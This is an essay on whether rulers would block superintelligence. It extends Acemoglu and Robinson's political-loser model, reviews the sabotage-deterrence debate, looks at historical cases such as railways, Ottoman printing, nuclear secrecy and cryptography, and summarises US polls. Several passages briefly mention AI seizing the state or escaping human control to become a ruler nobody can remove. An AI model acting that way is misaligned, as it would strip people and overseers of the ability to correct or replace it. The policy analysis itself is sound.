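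The result is different for superintelligence, which could raise output by far more than 10%. The right side of the condition can never exceed 1, so the ruler never blocks a technology once *α*(1/2 + *μ*) reaches 1. Since *μ* is never negative, doubling output is always enough to prevent blocking, however much of the ruler's advantage the technology destroys. Rulers are much more likely to block small improvements, because they gain almost nothing from them and will refuse them for even a little extra safety. Taken literally, the model implies that superintelligence is one of the technologies a ruler is least likely to block.

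That conclusion depends on the formula's built-in assumption that a ruler who adopts the technology survives at least half the time. This may be reasonable for railways, but it is much less reasonable for a technology that could let a company, a general or the machine itself take over the state.

The condition is easy to extend to worse odds, though Acemoglu and Robinson do not do this themselves. Let *s* be the ruler's chance of staying in power with the technology and *q* the chance without it. The ruler adopts if *αs* is at least *q*, and so blocks only if *s* is below *q*/*α*. For a ruler with a 90% chance of surviving without superintelligence, the results are:

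| Gain in output | The ruler blocks if the chance of surviving adoption is below |
|---|---|
| 10% more | 82% |
| Twice as much | 45% |
| Ten times as much | 9% |

A ruler offered ten times the output would go ahead with only a 10% chance of keeping power, and so would block superintelligence only if it looked almost certain to end their rule. A ruler with weaker prospects is even harder to deter. If *q* is 50%, the 10% threshold falls to 5%.

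In the original model, the same gain is available again in every period, so a tenfold gain makes expected revenue infinite unless the ruler cares very little about the future. The comparison still works for a single gain, as long as the ruler's later prospects are the same after either choice.

A more serious problem is the assumption that ten times the revenue is worth ten times as much to the ruler, since few people value money that way. If the ruler values it only twice as much, the threshold goes back up to 45%. The model also makes no distinction between a ruler who loses power by retiring and one who dies along with everyone else. It therefore omits a reason to block superintelligence that a leader would have if they believed it might kill everyone.

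### What leaders want from office

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler collects tax revenue and also a fixed reward, *R*, while in office. *R* does not grow with technology. They had in mind the income that Russian and Austrian landowners drew from peasants under nearly feudal conditions. For a modern leader, *R* could include status, the power to appoint allies or protection from prosecution.

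Larger fixed rewards make blocking more likely. With the same 10% gain and *γ* = 1.8, a ruler whose *μ* is 0.2 would stay in power 70% of the time after adopting and 76% after refusing. With no fixed rewards, this ruler just barely adopts, since 1.1 × 0.70 is 0.77, slightly more than 0.76. If the ruler also values next period's income at 90% of this period's, fixed rewards worth more than about a fifth of tax revenue are enough to make the ruler block.

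In this version, blocking can end by itself, whereas in the simpler model a country that starts out blocking never stops. Each new ruler adopts some new technology, so output rises slowly until taxes matter more to rulers than the fixed rewards. After that, every ruler innovates.

The same change also greatly affects the result when the model is extended to superintelligence. Suppose a leader values the fixed rewards of office four times as much as the revenue. Ignoring later periods, a tenfold gain in output now raises the total value of office only from 5 to 14. If the leader has a 90% chance of staying in office without the technology, they block it when adopting it would lower that chance below 32%, compared with 9% without the fixed rewards. A leader who cares only about staying in office blocks any technology that makes that less likely, however rich it would make the country.

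Whether large gains lead leaders to adopt a technology depends on what those leaders want. Growth may bring a president popularity, a stronger army and money to spend. Legislators and senior officials get a smaller share of these benefits, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose power earlier than presidents. This gives them more reason to block superintelligence, although in most countries they would need to act together to do it.

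Acemoglu and Robinson also find that rulers are less likely to block a technology when the workforce is educated, because skilled workers increase what industry adds to tax revenue. This probably doesn't apply to machines that do the skilled work themselves.

### Foreign rivals as a reason to adopt

A ruler can also lose power to an invading army, so Acemoglu and Robinson suppose that the ruler discovers a threat of invasion in the coming period. The invasion is more likely to succeed if the rival has better technology, so innovating protects the ruler against invasion even if it may also make him more likely to lose power at home.

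The middle ruler in the first table blocked the innovation because refusing was worth 0.94 and adopting 0.88. If this ruler also faces a rival whose technology is 25% better, the chance of escaping conquest, in the simplest version of the threat, is 80% without the innovation and 88% with it. Multiplying each value by the matching chance gives 0.75 for refusing and 0.77 for adopting, so the ruler now adopts. In this example, a rival 7% ahead would have been enough to change the decision.

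The cases behind this result are Russia after its defeat in the Crimean War and Japan after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. In both, a government that had resisted economic change began to promote it. Foreign rivalry is also a familiar theme in debates about AI. Countering China is a rare point of agreement between Democrats and Republicans, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

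If this carries over to superintelligence, a leader may support the technology while fearing what it will do to their own position. It would then be hard to tell whether a government racing to build it sees the danger to itself.

In the model, however, the rival does not speed up in response to the ruler's innovation or try to stop it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to study a race in which both sides choose. As summarized in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, and undermines liberal democracy. If liberal democracy is undermined, even the winning country's incumbents might lose their positions.

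### Foreign rivals as saboteurs

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to attack a rival that gets too far ahead, whereas in Acemoglu and Robinson's model foreigners attack a country that falls behind. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which no state dares to make a bid for superintelligence because it can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They present this as a description of how major powers may soon behave and deny that they are calling for attacks.

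*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could design weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence. Russia would not believe an American promise to use such a system peacefully, and would be in danger anyway if the Americans lost control of it. Rivals therefore have a reason to act before the system exists. They could begin with hacking, move on to covert damage and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. The clearest trigger for such attacks would be fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion.

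Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

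Together these give about 25%. The numbers are one researcher's judgment, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely overall even when each step is more likely than not. Delaney also counts the fall of the Chinese Communist Party as a form of losing power. For an authoritarian government, then, fear of a foreign rival and fear of losing power at home can be almost the same, and its behavior may not show which one motivates it.

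A simple extension of the ruler's condition suggests that the threat of sabotage may not be enough to deter a leader from pursuing superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence would multiply output by ten, but rivals have a 90% chance of wrecking the project and leaving the country where it started. Expected output would still be 1.9 times its current level, so a leader with nothing to fear at home would try. The threat matters more to a leader who is already worried about losing power at home. Such a leader would block the project if it cut their chance of keeping power below 47%, compared with 9% without the threat of sabotage.

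Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND made a similar point without the arithmetic, arguing that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and it may choose safer methods to avoid provoking anyone. They also think few states would continue if they expected each attack to be worse than the last. The calculation above leaves out the risk that such attacks lead to war.

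In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, also at RAND, doubts that a threat to sabotage a rival's AI sites is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and no obvious event would mark the time to strike. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that neither side faces a sudden and total disadvantage. That would remove much of the motive for sabotage, unless automated research produced a sudden lead. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from such research to superintelligence at months to years, long enough for rivals to respond.

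States have sabotaged one another's weapons programs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on the Nazi nuclear project and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean ones. None of those targets could retaliate with a large nuclear arsenal, so the cases are weak evidence of whether China or the United States would attack the other. Better defenses could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became immune to hacking and covert damage, the only remaining threat would be missiles.

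Some people in Washington now openly discuss attacking a rival's AI projects. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, said the United States should consider military strikes on Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching AGI (Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). His proposal is not government policy. WinFuture's German news report on it was headlined *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), or "crazy proposal". Delaney had already listed this obstacle: military attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted practice.

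### Keeping the technology for oneself

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler can only adopt an innovation for the whole country or refuse it. A real government could also use superintelligence itself and keep it from everyone else. This is consistent with their theory, because they note that rulers will always adopt a technology that raises output without making them easier to replace. A ruler who can restrict access to superintelligence may be able to turn it into that kind of technology.

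Blocking is much less attractive if the ruler has a third choice, a government monopoly. To extend the model further, suppose a ruler has a 90% chance of staying in power without superintelligence and a 5% chance if everyone can use it. General release would multiply output by ten, but at those odds it is worth only 0.5 to the ruler, against 0.9 for blocking. If a government monopoly would only triple output but leave the ruler an 85% chance of staying in power, it is worth 2.55, nearly three times as much as blocking. A ruler who feared losing power would then restrict access to superintelligence rather than stop its development.

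Japan's rulers did something similar in the nineteenth century. They industrialized quickly, but strengthened the central government and left much of industry to a few wealthy families who worked closely with it. They also adopted a constitution on the Prussian model, with an upper house reserved largely for the ruling elite. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret this as a way for the rulers to modernize while keeping the risk of being replaced low.

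AI could make such a strategy easier, because it can also help a government control people. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a later model by Acemoglu and coauthors in which a government can share wealth, regulate automation or repress its citizens. They find that automation and repression reinforce each other. A leader could also use military AI to seize more power, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls a "self-coup". Superintelligence would increase that leader's advantage as the incumbent.

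Under a monopoly, the company that builds the system could become the real ruler, as in the story told by 80,000 Hours. Rules written to protect the government may also protect the leading companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises caution about a central AI regulator, because AI may upset the existing order and regulated firms often shape the rules to suit themselves.

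### Rulers who doubt the danger, and successors who are not rulers

The model also assumes that the ruler knows how large the gain and the danger are. Leaders who think superintelligence is decades away, or just another kind of software, will see no threat to their position and will let it develop. In the formula, *γ* is then 1 and the ruler never blocks. Delaney finds that influential people in China are more doubtful than those in the United States that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. When Mazarr wrote, most reports agreed that Chinese experts did not think a moment of decisive disadvantage was approaching. A government may therefore be doing nothing only because nobody in it believes the predictions about superintelligence. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model the ruler can choose again in every period, but a real government that waited to be convinced might no longer be able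 to stop the technology.

In the model, citizens choose the new ruler, who taxes them and can lose power in turn. A company that took over with superintelligence would not need their consent, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that such a company could make a temporary lead permanent. If the new ruler were a machine outside human control, no later ruler could replace it. The model also doesn't let a government seize such a company before it takes over.

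Acemoglu and Robinson prove that, in their model, blocking an innovation always leaves society worse off, partly because the innovation would have made bad rulers easier to remove. The proof does not apply to a technology that might kill people or leave them with a ruler they could never remove. Superintelligence might do either, so a leader who blocked it for purely selfish reasons could still be protecting everyone else.

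Finally, the citizens in the model always want the innovation, and they punish a ruler who refuses it. If voters feared superintelligence, blocking it could help a leader stay in power, and even a leader with almost no incumbency advantage would have a reason to do it.

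## Earlier technologies that governments blocked or kept secret

Real governments have often found it difficult to block a technology, although the ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model can always do so. Economists cite railways in the Russian and Habsburg empires and printing in the Ottoman Empire as cases where rulers held back progress to stay in power. Nuclear physics and cryptography (the science of codes) are closer to AI, because the US government tried to control knowledge that private researchers could discover themselves.

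### Railways in the Russian and Habsburg empires

Francis I, the Habsburg emperor until 1835, rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", according to a history that Acemoglu and Robinson quote. After the French Revolution, his officials believed that factories would create a class of urban workers who would spread revolutionary ideas, so they tried to keep people on the land. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the empire got its first railway only after Francis died, and the government under Metternich continued his policies until the revolution of 1848. The state then freed the peasants and began to promote industry.

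Nicholas I of Russia, who became tsar in 1825 during an attempted coup by army officers, had similar fears. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, objected that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". The government also worried that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities and that education would turn people against the monarchy. Russia built very few railways for its size during Nicholas's reign, which ended in 1855, though more than the single line Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Trains ran from St. Petersburg to the palace town of Tsarskoye Selo by 1837 and to Moscow by 1851. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II started building railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system.

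The Russian and Habsburg empires resisted industrialization for about thirty years, and stopped because not changing had come to look more dangerous than changing. The rulers had been right that industrialization was dangerous. Russia's new industrial workers went on strike in large numbers in 1902 and 1903 and helped to make the revolution of 1905. But historians also commonly blame the Habsburg Empire's collapse at the end of the First World War on its slow industrialization.

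Elites elsewhere had the same fears but came to accept industry. Before 1848 the Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, opposed factories in the eastern provinces because they expected socialism to follow, and the state mostly supported industries with military uses. The Junkers later allied themselves with the industrialists. Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the German upper house, enough for its conservative elite to block most laws it disliked, and tariffs protected the Junkers' farm income. In Britain the House of Lords protected the landowners until the early twentieth century, and many landowners also had money in trade. Japan's rulers, who had banned almost all overseas trade, industrialized under foreign threat but kept power within a small group. If these cases are a guide, incumbents will resist superintelligence less when someone offers them a secure position in the new order.

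### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

By 1480 more than 110 presses were operating in Western Europe. The first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script, published its first book in Istanbul in 1729. The traditional explanation for this delay is that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in the 1480s and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515.

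Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, doubt that the edict is authentic but believe that the sultans severely restricted printing in Arabic script. They argue that printing threatened the sultans' tax revenue. Religious scholars told people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made taxes cheaper to collect. The scholars' authority came from teaching students face to face, and cheap books would have let people learn without them. The sultans welcomed firearms, however, because guns strengthened the soldiers who fought their wars and collected their taxes. The Ottomans first encountered firearms in the 1380s, and the sultan's infantry began using them within a few decades.

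In their model, the ruler's revenue is proportional to *θe^(γθ)*. Here *θ* (theta) is output, set to 1 without the new technology, and *γ* (gamma) measures how the technology affects the ruler's legitimacy, with negative values meaning that it reduces legitimacy. If unrestricted printing would double output and *γ* is −0.8, the sultan would collect about 10% less by allowing it than by banning printing. But if he allowed only enough printing to raise output by 25%, he would collect about 2% more than under a ban. A complete ban is his best choice only when *γ* is below −1. Rulers in this model will therefore often permit the harmless uses of a technology and forbid the rest.

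The Ottomans restricted printing by alphabet, which officials could check far more easily than the content of every book. Jewish immigrants opened a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians opened one in the 1560s, each printing in their own alphabet. Coşgel and his coauthors think the restriction ended because religious scholars became less useful to the sultan. By the eighteenth century, a few families held many of the highest religious posts, corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation, and local notables had become another source of support for the sultan. In the 1720s, Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Turkish on nonreligious subjects. The government lifted the prohibition on Islamic subjects in 1802.

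The historian Kathryn Schwartz argued that the Ottoman sultans never banned printing. In her abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she attributes the story to European scholars who wanted to explain why the Ottomans were inferior. Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz, says Schwartz traced the story to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a traveler who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence. Historians had mentioned four decrees, but Schwartz found evidence for only two. One, from 1588, told officials to let European merchants sell Arabic books, and the other gave Müteferrika permission to print.

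The sultans may have restricted printing even though the edict has not been found. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, also finds no archival evidence for the edict, but cites a French naturalist who visited in the 1540s and reported that Istanbul's Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector planned to print Arabic text in Hebrew letters because "the Turks do not want" Arabic type.

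Sabev also gives evidence that few people wanted printed books. In the 1670s an Istanbul bookseller could not sell a handsome Arabic edition of Avicenna's medical textbook, printed in Rome in 1593, although handwritten copies cost far more. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence listed 810 unsold copies. Libraries, scribes and secondhand dealers seem to have met most readers' needs. Even with permission, Ottoman printers produced only 33 books in Turkish during the eighteenth century, and Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real start of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions to the nineteenth. Those low figures don't prove that demand was weak, because the government had excluded religious books, which were probably the most likely to sell.

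The religious scholars did not all oppose printing either. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) finds that three judges checked Müteferrika's books for mistakes and that scholars later ran presses themselves. Both happened after the sultan had given permission, so they are little evidence of what earlier scholars wanted.

The most likely explanation is an informal limit on Arabic type and weak demand, so this is a poor example of a ruler blocking a technology out of fear. The clearest Ottoman controls came much later, in 1857 and 1858, when the government set rules for opening presses and punishments for publishing texts against the state. Printing was already well established by then.

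### Nuclear secrets

American scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before their government asked them to. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to withhold papers on splitting uranium because he feared Nazi Germany would build a bomb. The first attempt failed, partly because French researchers did not join. A government committee was not interested in controlling the information, and in April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings told the scientists to censor themselves. By June they had a system for reviewing papers. One paper they withheld reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and chose heavy water instead, but could never get enough of it.

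After the war, Congress made secrecy the default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created "Restricted Data", which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power. Such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official decision. The rule also applies to private citizens, so a physicist working alone without a security clearance could have no right to possess their own discovery.

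When the U.S. Congress debated the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, lawmakers were mainly afraid of foreign atomic bombs. The first draft left basic science free, but nobody could say where basic science ended, and news of Soviet spying arrived during the debate. Congress acknowledged in the Act that atomic energy might affect "social, economic, and political structures" in ways nobody could yet determine. Nothing in Quist's account suggests that members feared for their own positions.

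US secrecy about the atomic bomb did not stop a rival for long. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, three years after the Atomic Energy Act became law, according to a Physics World review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists prepared a manuscript on the futility of scientific secrecy soon after the war.

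The law worked better against Americans. In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 copies of an issue because of a few sentences about the hydrogen bomb. In the 1960s four companies stopped their research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, when the government asked them to. The main exception came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government won a temporary court order against publication, then dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

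Congress loosened the rules in 1954, largely because companies wanted to build power stations and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Quist points out that sharing it meant accepting some risk that those countries would build weapons. But the "born classified" rule is still law, and so are controls on fissionable material. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) made it unlawful to possess or transfer such material without authorization. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades. Treaties and alliances are part of the reason, but a country also has to obtain uranium and build plants that are difficult to hide.

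### Cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that good codes would make those communications unreadable. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that let two strangers communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. The next year an NSA employee warned the engineering society publishing such research that it might be violating arms-export rules. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin computer scientist's patent application, then lifted it within months after protests. By the early 1980s the NSA had settled for asking researchers to show it their papers.

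Secrecy could not have prevented the discovery of public-key cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, had worked out the main ideas by the early 1970s and kept them secret until 1997, but American researchers found them independently.

The US government's export controls treated strong encryption as a weapon, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found the right one in about eight days using spare computers. Products sold within the US could use 128-bit keys, which have roughly 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

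Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program in 1991, and people abroad soon had copies. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. His supporters also published the code as a printed book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. Hardly anyone bought the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration offered as a compromise in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls, but government agencies would hold copies of the keys.

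A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech, and software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors. In January 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most of the export limits on encryption. The controls had lasted more than twenty years and left many products with weak encryption, but they never kept strong encryption from people who wanted it.

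Officials in this case feared that the state would lose one of its powers, much as Hammond worries about a government that cannot keep up with its citizens.

### Conditions for lasting control

Four features seem to have made control easier: few producers, scarce materials, facilities that are hard to hide, and little commercial demand. The table also includes AI, with a separate row for open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models.

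| Technology | Few producers | Scarce materials | Visible facilities | Weak commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Printing in Arabic script | Yes | Partly | Partly | Probably |
| Nuclear materials | Yes | Yes | Yes | At first |
| Nuclear information | At first | No | No | At first |
| Cryptography | No | No | No | No |
| AI chips and data centers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
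| Released open-weight models | No | No | No | No |

Scarce materials probably mattered most in determining whether governments could control a technology. The US government tried to control nuclear information and nuclear materials under the same law, and the materials proved far easier to restrict. Commercial demand weakened controls, as companies pressed for looser rules in both 1954 and the 1990s and largely got them.

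Railways had highly visible facilities and few builders, yet the two empires could not keep blocking them because their rivals were building them too. A government's physical control over its own territory doesn't stop its rivals from building, so only an agreement that covers those rivals fully solves the problem.

AI chips and data centers have three of the four features. A handful of companies design the most advanced chips, one company in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print their finest circuits. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city. A government could therefore find and stop a very large training project more easily than it could find a cryptographer, and probably more easily than a centrifuge plant under a mountain.

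The missing feature is a serious problem. Nuclear power had no paying customers in 1946, yet industry won looser rules within eight years. AI companies already have large revenues and investors to satisfy. But software companies in the 1990s were united against export controls, while leading AI companies might welcome restrictions that hurt their smaller or more open competitors, as O'Shaughnessy feared.

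A released open-weight model has none of the four features. It is a file that people can copy as easily as they copied Zimmermann's program. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, so a government could limit how many copies people run, but it could not recall the file. The best open-weight models are only months behind the strongest closed ones. To keep superintelligence scarce, a government would have to act before anyone released or stole the weights, and keep acting as better methods reduced the computing power that others needed to build their own.

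Secrecy would be harder to impose on AI research than it was on nuclear research in 1946. Quist notes that many leading American scientists had worked on a secret project during the war, which made peacetime controls seem less strange to them. AI researchers have published their work for decades, and thousands around the world already know how to train large models. A "born classified" rule for AI could cover new discoveries, but people in other countries could make the same discoveries, as with cryptography.

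### Limits of the comparison

These four cases are famous because a government did something memorable, or because people believed it had. A fair sample would also include technologies that threatened rulers who did nothing, and any that rulers suppressed so thoroughly that nobody remembers them. The list of features also comes from looking back at cases whose outcomes are known, and with four features and four cases, several explanations fit equally well. None of these technologies could make its own plans, so the cases contain no evidence about what happens when a technology tries to escape control.

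Motives are harder still to establish. Francis I reportedly gave his reason, but nobody has found a sultan's explanation for the lack of Turkish presses. Coşgel and his coauthors infer fear from that lack, but weak demand would also account for it. Drawing on Schwartz's work, Blair warns that historians repeated the story of the ban because it suited what they already believed. Someone who expects rulers to protect themselves can easily make the same mistake about AI.

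A better test is to compare how one government treats different technologies, as Coşgel and his coauthors do with guns and printing. A government that restricts AI for fear of accidents should also be cautious about its own military and surveillance systems. If it rushes to adopt such systems while restricting tools that help its critics organize or persuade, fear of losing power is the more likely explanation.

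## What opinion polls show

American polls suggest that superintelligence is an exception to Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that the public welcomes new technology. When pollsters describe superintelligence, most people do not want companies to build it, at least until someone has shown that it is safe. A politician who blocked it might therefore please voters. But few voters treat AI as a leading issue, and rewording the question can turn a large majority for a ban into a small minority.

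### Polls that ask about superintelligence

In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered US voters. It told them that superintelligent AI would outdo people in almost every field, including science, strategy and persuasion. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The first question was about companies, so the 58% may include people who would accept superintelligence built by a government laboratory.

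The same firm ran a longer survey a year earlier for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers 2,000 adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, including designing better AI and planning well enough to outmaneuver human organizations. About 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% or so would wait until it was proven safe and controllable. 16% were content with normal business development or something faster. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), puts the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible" at 5%.

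Two surveys from 2023 found majority support for preventing the development of AI smarter than humans. In September, YouGov polled 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI regulation. Asked whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 63% said yes and 16% said no, as reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes toward digital minds, runs a recurring survey called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train such systems.

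In September 2026 more than two-thirds of voters in another poll agreed with a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence completely and to pause AI development until guardrails exist, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The proposal combines two policies, so the result doesn't show how many voters wanted the ban and how many only wanted the pause.

### How wording changes the answer

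The clearest example of a wording effect comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

The two results are compatible, because someone can prefer standards to a ban and a ban to nothing. At least 29% of the sample must have held both preferences, since 63% and 66% add up to 129%. The 63% who chose a ban over nothing were therefore not necessarily demanding prohibition. Voters' support for keeping data centers out of their area also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was data centers without AI rules, and 38% when it was data centers with AI rules.

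The main results on stopping or delaying advanced AI vary with what the pollster asked:

| Source | Date of survey | Position | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer | September 2023 | Use regulation to prevent superintelligence | 63% |
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* | 2023 | Ban general AI that is smarter than humans | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette | Autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
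| Bryson Gillette | Autumn 2025 | Never develop it, or wait until it is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Temporarily ban more powerful AI, instead of no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Temporarily ban more powerful AI, instead of mandatory standards | 21% |
| Mousicos | September 2026 | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |

Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. When respondents were asked instead whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said they did, which leaves at most 63% in support. The AI Policy Institute's most striking figures come from agree-or-disagree questions. In its June survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter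 than humans until they can show they control it. Few people would object to an off switch if it had no downside, and neither statement mentioned one.

Most respondents have probably never considered whether anyone should build superintelligence, but people often answer questions about things they have never considered. In a test published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Pollsters therefore have to explain superintelligence before they ask about it, and the explanation can influence the answer. When the Future of Life Institute described superintelligence in its survey, it mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and it told respondents that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman level within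 months or even weeks.

Pollsters can test whether such opinions are more than a first reaction by presenting the opposing argument, as the University of Maryland did in 2025 with five proposals for regulating AI that Congress was considering. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five. Pollsters can also ask open questions. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone, and concern was widespread even though they weren't given a list of dangers. The desire for caution and rules seems real, but support for a ban on superintelligence is less certain because neither survey tested it.

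### Sponsors and samples

Much of the polling on superintelligence comes from groups that have a position on it and that choose the questions, the definitions and which results to publicize. But independent polls find about as much support for caution. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, about 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. A Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found that 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 favored moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

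Poll results can also depend on how pollsters recruit people. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take online surveys, often for a reward. A margin of error such as its 4.2 points accounts for chance, but not for ways volunteers may think differently from everyone else.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. In late 2024, 1,099 Americans from panels matched closely to the census and 1,510 from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies, answered the AIMS questions. A ban on developing sentient AI had 66% support in the census-matched sample and 57% on Prolific. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap, so a pollster could not remove it by reweighting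 the answers. The Prolific users saw less risk in AI, which suggests that opt-in samples don't always exaggerate public alarm.

### Whether opposition has grown

Opposition to superintelligence was already high in 2023, and there is no good evidence that it has grown since. The two surveys that year both found 63% in favor of preventing or banning it, and the most comparable later results are 64% and 58%. The questions differ too much for the 58% to show a decline.

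Americans' opinion of AI in general has worsened. In April 2025, 44% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That rose to 55% by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and was 53% in September. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Quinnipiac repeated the same questions over time, so these figures are better evidence of a trend than comparisons between pollsters.

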